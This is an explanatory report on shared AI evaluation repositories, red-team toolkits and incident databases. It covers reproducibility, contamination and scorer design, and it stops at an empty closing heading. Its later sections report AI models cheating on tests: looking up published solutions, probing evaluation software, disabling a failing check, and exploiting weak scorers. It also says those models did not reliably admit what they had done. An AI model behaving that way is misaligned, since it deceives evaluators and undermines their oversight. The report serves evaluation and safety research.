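# Shared repositories of AI evaluations, red-team scripts and incident reports: design, governance and risks

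## What these repositories hold and who uses them

Governments, companies, nonprofits and volunteers keep shared collections of tests for AI models, records of AI systems going wrong, and tools and prompts for attacking models. Most of these collections are public and online. A graduate student can use a test that a government institute helped to build, and an engineer about to release a chatbot can look up how a rival's similar one failed.

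These repositories are fairly young. Sean McGregor began the work that became the AI Incident Database (AIID) in late 2018 (McGregor, 2026, *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*), and the test collection Inspect Evals dates from 2024. They exist to share material openly, and that openness also causes most of their problems. An attacker can download a file of prompts as easily as a researcher can. A public test may end up in the next model's training data. Anyone who tampers with a popular collection can affect everyone who relies on it.

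### One invented example of each

Take an imaginary company, Northfirth Ferries, with a chatbot on its website that sells and changes tickets.

An evaluation suite is a set of tasks with the code that runs a model on them and scores the results. For example, a task might give the model a mock booking system with six passengers and tell it to move one of them, Ms Okafor, from the 9:00 sailing to the 11:30. The harness is the software that gives tasks to the model, lets it use tools and collects its answers. In this task, it supplies one tool to search the bookings and another to edit them. When the model stops, the scorer, which decides whether an answer or action counts as a success, checks in the bookings table that Ms Okafor is on the 11:30 and that the other five passengers have not been moved.

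The scorer checks the outcome of the task, regardless of what the model wrote about its own work. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls the scorer a "grader" and gives the example of a flight-booking agent. The agent may say that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose, with permission, to find its weaknesses. The target is often a safeguard, a measure meant to stop a model from giving harmful help or acting harmfully. Suppose Northfirth has instructed its chatbot never to reveal the staff discount code, which is "puffin". A red-team script to check this has three parts:

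- The connection to the model: the chatbot's address, an access key and a few settings, so that the script can send messages and collect replies without anyone typing.
- The prompt set: a file of, say, 200 messages that try to get the code out of the chatbot, some of them by asking plainly and others by roundabout means.
- The scorer: a few lines of code that search each reply for the word "puffin" and count the hits.

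The script ends by writing a log, which might show that the code leaked in 7 of 200 attempts. That count could be too low, because the scorer would miss a reply that gives the code away by describing a small black-and-white seabird with an orange beak. Prompts, scripts, tools and logs of this kind are called red-team material. The script is structured much like an evaluation, but its prompts are written to make the system fail. When the target is a real safeguard, those prompts are the part an attacker would want.

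An incident is, roughly, a real event in which an AI system led to harm, loss or a policy violation. The record below follows the fields that Atherton and McGregor (2026) set for AIID's editors in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*.

- Title: Northfirth Ferries Chatbot Reportedly Sold Tickets for Cancelled Sailing
- Date: 14 March 2026
- Description: A customer-service chatbot reportedly sold 31 tickets for an evening crossing that the company had cancelled that morning. Passengers arrived to find no ship, and several paid for hotel rooms. The company refunded the tickets and took the chatbot offline for two days.
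- Developer: Harbourside Software
- Deployer: Northfirth Ferries
- Harmed parties: ferry passengers
- Implicated system: customer-service chatbot
- Reports attached: two local newspaper articles

The word "reportedly" is there because AIID records publicly documented allegations and does not rule on whether each one is true. Its editors also keep the evidence separate from their own summary. They call the newspaper articles "reports" and the summary an "incident ID". They would add a third article about the same evening to the existing record.

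### The main repositories

- Inspect Evals is a library of tests for language models, covering coding, mathematics, cybersecurity, safeguards and much else. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, built it with two partner organisations, and according to the project's own description in the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect Evals* (2026) a London nonprofit, Generality Labs, now maintains it.
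- Hugging Face is a company that hosts datasets and models for anyone to download, including the questions behind many tests; Inspect Evals installs its download software as a matter of course.
- Open red-team toolkits are programs that send ready-made attack prompts to a model and score the replies. One of the best known is garak.
- AIID is a database of incidents that human editors compile, largely from news coverage, under a nonprofit called the Responsible AI Collaborative.
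- The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) belongs to the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and gathers its entries from the news automatically.
- MITRE ATLAS is a catalogue of the ways in which people attack AI systems, with countermeasures and case studies, from the American nonprofit MITRE.
- AVID, the AI Vulnerability Database, collects failures of general-purpose AI systems and is a project of another American nonprofit, the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance.

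The OECD's AIM is much larger than AIID. AIID's numbering had reached 1618 by the end of July 2026, according to Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, while AIM's counter showed about 17,048 entries in September. Their methods account for much of the gap. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a daily process in which language models sort clusters of news articles into incidents, hazards and unrelated events, so AIM's total includes events that could plausibly have led to harm but did not. AIID's editors read and write up their cases one by one. Neither number measures how often AI causes harm. Atherton warns of this, noting that AIID's additions from May to July included a cluster from Kosovo partly because he had searched the Kosovan press for older cases.

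The three kinds of material also overlap more in practice than the ferry examples suggest. Inspect Evals includes tests made of attack prompts, since the simplest way to measure a safeguard is to try to get past it. AVID mixes all three kinds. Its 2026 relaunch added 277 reports, which Majumdar's *What's New in AVID* says include ordinary software flaws in AI tools, results from garak and from the software Inspect Evals runs on, and failures that outside companies submitted.

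The users are just as varied. Allaire's *Announcing Inspect Evals* addresses model developers, academics and government safety institutes. MITRE offers ATLAS to security analysts, AI developers and companies' internal red teams. Policy staff use the incident collections to see what is going wrong and how attention is shifting. For instance, the OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts AIM's entries into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of coverage over time.

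### Paying once

All these collections are built on the assumption that many groups can reuse one group's work with little effort or expense. For example, one coding benchmark in the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect Evals* catalogue has 100 tasks that took its makers more than 500 hours of work. Another team can use it by downloading it and paying to run the model. Allaire writes that before there was a common library, test code was kept within separate organisations, which duplicated one another's work, missed out on peer review and ran fewer tests than they wanted.

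McGregor makes the same case for sharing records of failures. He argues that aviation became safe because the industry archived and studied its accidents, and that without a shared record of AI failures "every product team starts from zero".

Some of this reuse does happen. The MIT Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* classifies incidents from the AI Incident Database (AIID) by type of risk and severity. AVID's software can import case studies from ATLAS. In November 2025 AIID sent out data equivalent to nearly 80,000 copies of its whole collection, but this is a poor count of readers because automated programs may account for a good part of it. AIID's hosting bill jumped the following month. Users get the data for free, so the steward, the organisation responsible for running the repository, has to pay for hosting.

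People use material from shared repositories much more readily than they contribute it, at least for incidents. McGregor had hoped that companies and governments would also collect and share incidents, but he concedes that after eight years this has not happened in the way he wanted. The reasons people contribute less depend largely on the kind of material they would be sharing.

### How the three kinds differ

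| | Test tasks | Red-team material | Incident records |
|---|---|---|---|
| What makes an item useful | A scorer that judges correctly, and tasks hard enough to tell models apart | Prompts that others can rerun, with the exact model and version they worked on | A source that readers can check, and enough about the cause to prevent a repeat |
| How fast it goes stale | As fast as models master the tasks or train on the answers | Quickly, once the developer fixes the weakness | Slowly |
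| Whom publication could harm | People who trust the scores, if models have already seen the questions | Users and operators of systems that still have the weakness | Victims whom the record identifies, and companies if the allegation is false |
| Who would rather keep it private | Authors who want the test to stay unseen, and owners of copyrighted questions | Developers who have not yet fixed the weakness | Companies that expect lawsuits |

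The three kinds of material probably differ most in how quickly they go out of date. LiveBench, one of the tests in the Inspect Evals catalogue, is updated regularly with new questions because old ones are expected to leak into training data. Incident records stay useful for longer. AIID's additions in the summer of 2026 included a wrongful arrest from 2021 in which the police had allegedly relied on facial recognition, and the five-year delay does not make the case less instructive. A red-team prompt that defeats one version of a model may not work on the next, which makes it less useful to both attackers and defenders, though defenders can still use it to check that an old weakness has not come back.

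A report's usefulness depends on its detail, which varies a lot even within one collection. AVID's *Database* grades its reports by how much evidence supports them. An "issue" rests on one example or a handful, an "advisory" on several incidents, and a "measurement" on data and a metric, while a "detection" is a measurement bad enough to cross a set threshold. AVID also lists reproducible detail, down to the particular model and dataset, as one of its two main differences from AIID. Both engineers and attackers need that detail to repeat a failure.

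Incident records put different people at risk. AIID's guide tells editors to describe the harmed party as a group where possible and to name a person only when the name adds something and is appropriate. Companies worry about lawsuits, because a plaintiff's lawyer would ask for a frank internal account of how a product hurt someone. McGregor thinks this is the main reason the firms that understand AI failures best are reluctant to write them down.

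### Three meanings of "open"

People call nearly all of these repositories "open", but the word can mean quite different things. Open code lets anyone read, run and change the software. Open data lets anyone download and reuse the contents. Open participation lets outsiders add or correct entries.

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is mostly open. Its *Contact and Follow* page lists the code under the MIT licence, which allows almost any reuse, and the complete database can be downloaded from the site. Anyone can submit a report anonymously, but editors decide what to record as an incident.

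Inspect Evals has open code, but it has narrowed who can contribute. When it launched in 2024, Allaire invited anyone to submit new tests and said more than a dozen people had already done so. The project now accepts code changes only from contributors it has approved in advance. Others can report a fault and upload logs that demonstrate it, or list their own test in a register that links to code they keep elsewhere.

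It also shows that code can be open when the data is not. One of its mathematics tests draws on a dataset of 12,500 competition problems, which was taken down after a copyright notice from The Art of Problem Solving, a publisher of mathematics books. The catalogue still lists the test, but someone who installs the software today gets the code for running it without access to the official dataset.

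Anyone can read the OECD's monitor, but the OECD grants no right to reuse the news material in it, and a process for outsiders to submit incidents is still in development. ATLAS publishes its catalogue of attacks and countermeasures. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes new code for imitating such attacks in a company's own systems, but at the time the code's public release was only planned.

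Contributing can also be laborious, even where participation is formally open. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and found that the ATLAS form had 53 fields, 15 of them compulsory, while the AIID form had 19, 7 of them compulsory. MITRE has since introduced new submission routes, which may have made submitting to ATLAS easier.

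## How a shared evaluation repository is built and kept reliable

Inspect Evals is a library of ready-made tests that runs on separate software called Inspect. The UK AI Security Institute released Inspect to the public in May 2024, and Allaire announced the library that November. Inspect Evals' *About the Register* traces the library back to May as well, when it was a handful of examples for people learning the framework. Different teams run the framework and the library, an arrangement that Jay, the library's head of technology and standards, called "pretty confusing".

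To write a test for Inspect, an author supplies a dataset, a solver and a scorer. For the ferry test, the dataset would hold the booking requests and the correct final bookings for each. The solver is the procedure the model goes through, including the prompt, the search and editing tools, and the number of turns it gets. The scorer is the same check of the bookings table as before. Inspect itself connects to the model (its guide lists more than 20 providers), uses a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) to run any code the model writes, and saves a log of what happened.

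Organisations with their own software have switched to Inspect. Apollo Research, which tests AI models, had already run tens of thousands of samples on its own framework. In *Apollo is adopting Inspect*, it explains that it dropped that framework after a three-month trial, partly to avoid duplicating others' work.

The library had more than 70 evaluations in July 2025, more than 90 that September, and over 120 by May 2026. The May 2026 collection contained more than 200 tasks, because one evaluation can hold several. For example, FORTRESS has one task made of adversarial prompts and another made of benign ones.

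### From research code to a working test

Most of these tests began as code that researchers wrote for a paper, and such code is often buggy or poorly documented. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes eight months of turning this code into tests that other people could run. The maintainers ranked candidate tests and favoured those that were well known, came from a credible source, filled a gap in the library and were still hard for the best models. They also wanted published results for at least one leading model because, according to Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide*, nobody can check that the new version behaves like the original without them.

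Volunteers did much of the work in five-week cohorts, each with one project manager and five to ten engineers. A contribution went through these steps:

1. The volunteer spent a week learning the framework.
2. The volunteer wrote a plan covering what the test measures, how it scores answers and how to verify it. The project manager and another volunteer reviewed the plan.
3. The volunteer wrote the code, along with small automatic tests for any custom tool or scorer. A partner then ran the evaluation on part of the data.
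4. Reviewers read the logs to confirm that a strong model or a person could actually complete the tasks. Otherwise a broken tool would look like a weak model.
5. The volunteer ran leading models on a portion of the test and compared the scores with the published ones. A gap of more than 5% called for an investigation.

Inspect Evals' *Benchmark Implementation Methodology* includes, among its planning-stage questions, what score a model would get by guessing at random or returning nothing. An author who skips this question can easily produce a test on which a model gets about half the marks without doing the task.

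The comparison with published scores revealed problems fairly often. Abbas and colleagues blame this mainly on papers that leave out settings such as the temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is. Contributors were also supposed to run the whole dataset, but because of the cost they often ran a random subset that cost at most $100 or covered 10–20% of the items. A subset can miss rare cases that matter. Somebody also had to repeat the manual checks whenever the code changed.

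The maintainers later handed much of the checking to AI agents. Inspect Evals' *Evaluation Checklist* required a report on whether a new test's name, data and scoring were valid, plus an analysis of its logs, and contributors could have an agent draft both. A human maintainer still read the code before accepting it. The standard log scan, described in Inspect Evals' *AGENTS.md*, looks for samples with misleading results. A model may have failed because of a network fault, a correct answer in the wrong format, or a refusal on ethical grounds. It may also have passed by "reward hacking", or exploiting a loophole to get credit without doing the task. The spending rule also became stricter, requiring a run on the full dataset or $5 of computing per model, whichever was cheaper, with at least 20 samples.

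Maintainers have to keep working on a test after they accept it. In a September 2025 funding request, the maintainers of the UK AI Security Institute's library set themselves a three-day limit for responding to bug reports and proposed changes, but expected to have only about two thirds of the engineering hours this would take.

### The move to a register

Keeping every test in one package eventually became unmanageable. The tests shared an installation, so tests that needed different versions of the same supporting software could conflict. When Hugging Face released version 4.0.0 of its software, some evaluations stopped working. Such a change can also make an evaluation behave differently without anyone noticing. Review was also a bottleneck, because the thorough checks that users wanted discouraged potential contributors.

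Since 8 May 2026 the library has accepted new listings for its register but no new test code. A listing is a short file that points to the author's own repository. It must name one exact saved version of the code (a commit), so the author's later edits do not change what users download. To point the listing to a newer version, the author must submit the change for approval.

Submissions then go through two rounds of checks, according to the user guide for the Inspect Evals register. The first is mechanical and confirms that the file has the right fields, the code is public, the commit exists and no other test has the same name. In the second, Anthropic's Claude reads the code to check whether the test can run, whether the description matches what the code does, and whether the code contains anything dangerous, such as an attempt to steal passwords. Authors can appeal Claude's decision, and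 a maintainer can overrule it.

None of this shows that a registered test measures what its author claims. Most of the quality checks no longer block a submission, and the maintainers plan to show users the results and let them decide. Users had already complained in 2025 that they didn't trust some implementations and had to check them again themselves, which is the duplicated work a shared library should prevent. This problem will probably get worse for newly registered tests unless the maintainers adopt the minimum standards they are considering. On the other hand, one broken test can no longer break the others, and 120 evaluations were already more than a small team could maintain properly.

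### Why the same test gives different scores

Two competent teams can build the same test from the same paper and get different scores. The causes are usually small.

Prompt wording can affect a model's score. Suppose one version of the ferry test tells the model to "move Ms Okafor to the 11:30" and another adds "check with the customer if anything is unclear". A cautious model might respond to the second prompt with a question and stop, so Ms Okafor would still be on the 9:00 when the test is scored. The prompt that works best for one model may not suit another. Abbas and colleagues compared models without tuning the prompts for each, though they concede that a plain prompt can still favour some models by accident.

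The scorer also has to find the answer in what the model wrote. A crude scorer that looks only for "Answer: B" will mark "The answer is (B)" as wrong even when B is correct. In *ReconBench*, Amanfu (2026) reproduced a test in which models reconstruct the signalling networks of heart cells, and traced the main failure to a mismatch in the answer format rather than to the models' reasoning.

Limits on time and tools matter most for agents, which are models that work through a task in several steps. Some models write a plan in one turn and use a tool in the next, so a tight turn limit penalises them for their style. Inspect Evals' *Best Practices for Evaluations* recommends having a capable model attempt the task first to see how many turns it needs.

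Results also depend on which model is tested and how. Developers offer several versions under similar names, and the same version can behave differently at another temperature or through another access point. Changes to the harness can affect scores too. For example, a recent fix to Inspect enforces user permissions when an agent reads or writes files in the sandbox. An agent that could previously open a file it had no permission to read might score lower after that fix.

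Inspect's *Evals* lists the tests in a second collection, Harbor, next to those in Inspect Evals, which makes some of these differences easy to see. Both collections include DS-1000, a set of 1,000 data-science problems. The Inspect Evals version has the model generate an answer, while the Harbor version gives the problem to an agent, so the two measure rather different things. Frontier-CS has 238 problems in one collection and 172 in the other, which leaves out the research problems. Harbor also has two versions of a coding test called SWE-bench Pro, and the listing for one describes measures against cheating, such as blocking access to GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open code.

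Harbor's entry for RExBench, a test of whether agents can extend published research, includes a comparison with the original version. On one of its two tasks, the same agent scored 100% in Harbor and 66.67% in the original. Each score comes from only three runs, so the gap is a single failed run.

### What a repeatable score needs

Someone who wants to repeat a score needs to know all of these details. A good record for the ferry test might look like this:

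- Test: passenger rebooking, task version 3-A, 200 of 200 items
- Data: the exact revision of the dataset
- Model: full name with release date, temperature 0.7, at most 4,000 tokens (word fragments) per reply
- Software: version numbers of Inspect and of the test package
- Limits: 30 turns and 6 minutes per item
- Result: 140 correct (70%), standard error 3.2 points
- Published result: 72%, a difference of 2 points
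- Run: 14 September 2026, cost $4.10, with the command that started it
- Log: the full transcript for every item

The report template from Inspect Evals has most of these fields, including the difference from the published score and the cost.

A task version in Inspect Evals, such as "3-A", has a number and a letter. Under the project's *Task Versioning*, the number goes up when a change could affect scores, such as a corrected scorer or a new prompt. The letter advances when a change affects only how users start the test. A score from 3-A is therefore comparable with one from 3-B, but may not be comparable with one from 4-B.

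MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, went from version 3-A to 4-B within a week in February 2026. The maintainers had raised the time limit on each sample to six minutes, and a model with more time may do better. Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* illustrates the problem with made-up scores. GPT-4o gets 90.9% under version 3 and the newer GPT-5 gets 95.5% under version 4, but part of that improvement could come from the longer limit. To compare the models under the same version, a researcher can either rerun GPT-4o under version 4 or install version 3 and run GPT-5 on it. Both options cost money, and the first works only if GPT-4o is still available.

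Every Eval Ever collects results instead of tests. EvalEval, the coalition behind it, asks contributors for the temperature, the token limit, the harness and, for agents, the plan and limits of the evaluation. It welcomes scores from outsiders as well as from a model's developer, and anyone can flag a number that looks wrong. In 2025, Abbas and colleagues wanted a similar shared database of trusted results, so that organisations would stop paying to reproduce one another's numbers. How much money it saves depends on whether users trust the scores. Anyone who doubts a score will still have to rerun the test, though a full record at least makes that possible.

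Hugging Face's approach is somewhere between the two. A dataset's owner can register it as a benchmark by adding a configuration file, according to the platform's documentation, so the test is stored with its data rather than in a code library.

### When a gap between two scores is real

Scores can vary even with a perfect record, because a model's answers change from run to run and a test's questions are only a sample of the possible ones.

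The standard error measures how far a score is likely to stray for these reasons. If a model has probability p of getting an item right, a single item scored 0 or 1 has variance p(1 − p). Averaging over n independent items divides the variance by n, so the standard error of the score is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

With p = 0.70 and n = 200, the standard error is √(0.21/200) = 0.032, or 3.2 percentage points. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 64% to 76%. The formula assumes that the items are independent. If a test asks ten questions about each passage of text, a model that misreads one passage may get all ten wrong, and the formula will make the score look more precise than it is.

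Now suppose model A scores 70% on 200 items and model B scores 74% on a different 200. Their standard errors are 3.2 and 3.1 points. Because the scores are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(3.2² + 3.1²), or about 4.5 points. The 95% interval for B's lead runs from roughly −5 to +13 points, so B may be much better than A or slightly worse. Separating 70% from 74% this way would take nearly 1,000 items per model.

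A method that needs fewer resources is to give both models the same items. Much of the uncertainty in a score comes from which questions happen to be sampled, since a sample with many hard questions lowers every model's score. When two models answer the same questions, this variation affects both scores and mostly cancels out in the comparison.

We can see how much this helps from the difference in score on each item, which is +1 if only B got it right, −1 if only A did, and 0 if both succeeded or both failed. Suppose B alone solves 10 of the 200 items and A alone solves 2. B's lead is still 8 items, or 4 points. But the differences are zero on 188 items, so their standard deviation is only 0.24, and dividing by √200 gives a standard error of 1.7 points. The 95% interval for B's lead is now roughly 1 to 7 points, so the same two scores that meant very little on separate samples are now decent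 evidence that B is better.

The gain depends on the same questions being hard for both models. If their successes were unrelated, one would be right and the other wrong on about 81 of the 200 items, and the standard error would go back up to 4.5 points. Abbas and colleagues recommend the paired method. It can't be applied using only the two models' averages, which is a good reason for a repository to publish results for each item.

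Leaderboards make all of this harder because they rank many models at once, often without standard errors. Ten models make 45 pairs, and even if all ten were equally good, about two pairs would be expected to show a "significant" difference by chance at the 95% level.

The same arithmetic casts some doubt on the library's own checks. If a model's true score on a test is 70% and the 5% tolerance means five percentage points, a perfectly faithful copy of the test would miss the target almost half the time on 20 samples, the minimum under the later rules. On 100 samples, it would miss about a quarter of the time. A bad copy can also pass by luck. A match on a small sample is therefore weak evidence that an implementation is right, and a reviewer probably learns more from reading the logs.

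### How often to repeat each question

A model may answer the same question correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next. Running every question several times averages out this variation, but each repeat costs as much as the first run. Abbas and colleagues use a formula from Evan Miller of Anthropic to choose the number of repeats, K. They run 100 random questions 10 times each, then calculate the average variance between runs of the same question and the variance between the average scores of different questions. They make K large enough that the first variance divided by K is much smaller than the second.

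Suppose the variance between runs is 0.08 and the variance between questions is 0.13. With 200 questions, the standard error falls as follows:

| Runs per question | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 2.6 |
| Unlimited | 2.5 |

Running each question four times achieves most of the possible reduction in standard error, and six more runs barely help. Repeats cannot remove the uncertainty that comes from having only 200 questions. With 600 more questions, running all 800 once would take as many runs as running the 200 four times, and would lower the standard error to 1.6 points. The library's rules therefore prohibit contributors from repeating any question until their budget covers the whole dataset.

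The standard error covers only random variation. If the scorer rejects every correct answer that ends in a full stop, a larger sample will only make the wrong score more precise. AI judges, which are models that grade other models' answers, have a similar problem because their standards may differ from those of human experts. The maintainers advise having people or a stronger judge grade 50 to 100 of the answers, then using those grades to correct the original judge's scores before ranking anything.

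## What happens to a test once it is public

Publishing a test can make its scores misleading in ways that running more questions will not fix. Suppose Northfirth Ferries puts its 200 booking tasks online together with the correct final bookings. Four things could then go wrong:

- A developer gathers training data from the web, the tasks end up in it, and the next model has already seen the answers. This is contamination.
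- A developer keeps adjusting its model until the score on these 200 tasks goes up, whether or not the model gets better at changing tickets in general.
- A model with internet access finds the answers during the test and copies them.
- A model finds a way to satisfy the scorer without doing the task.

Each of these needs a different remedy. For instance, removing the tasks from the training data does not stop a model from looking them up.

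### Answers in the training data

Let p be the share of tasks a model would solve if it had seen none of them, and c the share that leaked into its training data. If the model always solves a leaked task and solves the others at its usual rate, its observed score is

c + (1 − c)p = p + c(1 − p).

A model that can solve half the tasks without having seen them (p = 0.50), and has seen 30% of them (c = 0.30), therefore scores 65%. An uncontaminated model that can solve 60% would rank below it. The leak adds less to a strong model's score. At p = 0.90, the same 30% adds 3 points.

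Anyone who knows the leaked share c can calculate the true rate p from the score, but outsiders almost never know c. A score of 65% could come from a model with no leaked tasks and a true rate of 65%, or from one that has seen half the test and has a true rate of 30%. The formula assumes that leaked tasks are as hard as the rest and that the model solves all of them. If it solves only 80% of the leaked tasks in the first example, it scores 59%.

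SWE-bench Verified is a well-documented case. OpenAI released this set of 500 programming problems in August 2024. In each, the model has to fix a real fault in an open-source project, and the scorer then checks the model's code with tests the model has not seen. Developers routinely reported their scores on it until February 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it would stop doing so and urged others to stop too.

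To look for contamination, OpenAI gave GPT-5 the details of each problem, including the original human fix, and 15 turns to get another model to reproduce what it had memorized. The models tested were GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. One AI judge rated how much new detail each reply contained, and another checked that GPT-5 had not supplied the answer in the worst cases. All three models reproduced the original fix or exact wording from the problem for some tasks. Gemini did so when given only a problem's identifier.

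This is strong evidence that all three models had seen some of the material, but OpenAI doesn't say how many problems each model could recite, and a model may also benefit from a page it can't recite.

OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. One required a setting that the problem description did not explicitly specify, and in its written reasoning the model identified roughly which release of the software had introduced that setting. The 31 problems are worth 6.2 points on a 500-item test, and the best score had risen by 6 points in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. The model may have guessed some of the solutions correctly, but memorization could plausibly account for gains as large as those people were interpreting as progress.

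### Tuning to the test

A developer can inflate its score on a public test without training on the answers, by using the test to choose which version of a model to release. Suppose it trains 20 versions, each with a true success rate of 70%, and releases the one that scores highest on the test's 200 public tasks. Each score has a standard error of 3.2 percentage points. If the scores vary independently, the highest will on average be about 1.9 standard errors above the true rate, at 76%. The released version would score about 70% on 200 new tasks.

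Versions of the same model tend to fail on the same tasks, which makes the effect smaller. Deliberate tuning, such as writing training exercises in the style of the test, can make it larger.

There is much less evidence of tuning than of contamination, partly because outsiders don't see the versions a developer tried and discarded. Scores can rise because of tuning or because models have improved. SWE-bench Pro is a harder test in the same style as SWE-bench Verified, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the leading models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Much of that rise is probably due to better programming. OpenAI had found less contamination in SWE-bench Pro than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model could recite a complete fix. Tuning may have contributed too, but we can't tell how much from the scores.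 Testing the models on new, equally hard tasks could show this, because a model that had only learned the old test would do worse on them.

### Looking up the answers

A model can find answers during a test even if the test came out after the model's training ended. In late 2025 CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI models, used a language model to search its old evaluation logs for such cases, and had people confirm the successful ones.

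One of the tests was Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges from past competitions. Competitors had posted solutions to many of them online. CAISI found three instances of GPT-5 solving a challenge by finding a published solution and one of OpenAI's older o3 doing so. It found none for the other models. On two of the 498 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, o3 succeeded after reading a newer version of the software that already contained the fix. These two tasks added only 0.4 percentage points to its score.

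The answer can also be in the test's own files. CAISI discovered that agents had found a Cybench solution accidentally left in a configuration file.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has since used a similar tool on its own cybersecurity tests. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as going outside a task's scope or breaking its rules to reach the goal by a shortcut. Every model AISI tested tried to cheat. The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Cheating rates did not consistently rise or fall with model capability.

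These rates are higher than CAISI's mostly because they include failed attempts and methods other than searching the web for solutions. Other common methods were attacking systems outside the test and probing the evaluation software for the answer. AISI reads the transcripts behind its published results by hand, and believes it missed no successful cheating in those results.

Asking a model what it did is a poor substitute for reading the transcript. The models did not reliably admit to what they had done, and they described it as wrong in less than half of cases. Their written reasoning often left it out too.

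### Weak scorers

Inspect Evals' log scan looks for "reward hacking", which here means exploiting a weak scorer. NIST, the US standards agency that CAISI belongs to, argues that whether the model knew it was breaking a rule doesn't matter for measurement. If the evaluator didn't intend the solution, the score may not measure what people think it does.

In CVE-Bench, an agent has to exploit a particular software vulnerability, and the scorer checks whether the target server shows the expected effect, such as becoming unresponsive. CAISI found that several models had produced the effect without using the vulnerability. GPT-4o, for example, overloaded one server with data. Some of the 15 tasks had loopholes that more than one model found, and the test's makers have since released a version that closes several of them. On SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI's o4-mini passed five of 498 tasks with code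 that satisfied the tests but would not have fixed the fault properly. In one case it disabled the failing check.

Keeping tasks secret does little to stop a model from finding loopholes in the scorer, because it can find them by trial and error during the test. Publishing the scorer may help models and developers find loopholes sooner, but it helps outside reviewers do the same.

Scorers can also be too strict. OpenAI's February audit examined the 138 SWE-bench Verified problems (27.6% of the set) that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4%:

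- In 35.5% of the problems, the tests insisted on details of the code that didn't matter. One required a function with a specific name that the problem description never mentioned.
- In 18.8%, the tests also checked for things the description had not asked for. In one case, the original programmers had fixed three faults at once, and the description covered only one of them.
- The remaining 5.1% had other flaws.

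The 59.4% applies only to problems that were hard for o3, so it is not the error rate of the whole test. It comes to 82 problems, or about 16% of the 500. A model that solved every other problem and none of these would score 83.6%. The best score was already 80.9%, so the test could show very little further real improvement.

Strict tests also make contamination worse. A programmer working from the description has no reason to choose the function name the test requires, but a model that has memorized the original fix can reproduce it. Passing such a test may depend mainly on memorization.

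OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that test in July. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final judgment that 200 were broken (27.4% of the public tasks). In a separate review, five engineers examined each flagged task, and 249 were judged broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the true figure could be higher.

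A pass rate of 80.3% is higher than these counts would suggest. If 200 tasks were broken, at most 531 were sound, but 80.3% is 587 tasks, so a model with that score passed at least 56 broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests lenient enough to accept incomplete fixes, but the agents put only about 30 tasks, or 4.1% of the test, in that category. The other passes could come from lucky guesses at unstated requirements, memorised answers, or tasks that the reviewers wrongly called broken.

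### Ways to protect a test

A marker string, often called a canary string, is a unique sequence of characters that a test's creators put in every file. AI developers can search their training data for the string and remove any document that contains it. This takes almost no effort, but it works only if developers do the search, and it misses questions that someone has copied to a forum without the string. A marker could not have protected SWE-bench Verified very well, because the bugs and their fixes were already public in the original projects, whose files had no marker.

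Authors can also encrypt the answers or put them behind a password, so that web crawlers collect only scrambled text. OpenAI recommends this along with strict use of marker strings. But everyone who wants to run the test needs the password, so authors often have to publish it or give it out widely. The protection fails if anyone posts an unlocked copy. A model that can browse the web and run code could also, in principle, unlock the file itself.

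A held-out set, which stays private, gives stronger protection, but somebody has to run the model on it. If the model runs only on its developer's computers, the steward must send the questions there and trust the developer not to keep them, though the steward can withhold the answers. Developers can also tune to a private test without seeing the questions if they get scores back often enough, by keeping whichever version scores best.

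Another approach is to replace the questions regularly, as LiveBench does. But the new questions may be harder or easier than the old ones, so this year's scores may not be comparable with last year's. Writing and checking new questions also takes a lot of work. Three experts reviewed each of the 1,699 candidate problems for SWE-bench Verified, and at least 82 problems in the final set were still flawed.

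A public test made of unsolved questions has no answers to leak when it comes out. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (Burnham, 2026) presents a public test of 68 questions from the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still unsolved in August 2026. Models have to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a formal language that lets software check a proof. A mistake in translating a problem into Lean could still make it easier than the original, and once somebody publishes a proof, later models can learn it. Few subjects other than mathematics have a supply of important unsolved questions whose answers a computer can check.

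These measures do little to stop a model from exploiting the scorer, and only some of them stop it from looking up answers. Cutting off internet access prevents web searches, but some tasks require downloading software, which is why CAISI had allowed access on SWE-bench Verified. The main alternative is to read the logs. CAISI warns that spot checks may miss rare behaviour. On its figures, if 2 of 498 runs contain a looked-up answer, someone who reads 50 logs at random will miss both about 80% of the time. AI tools can read all the logs, though they also miss cases.

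### What secrecy costs

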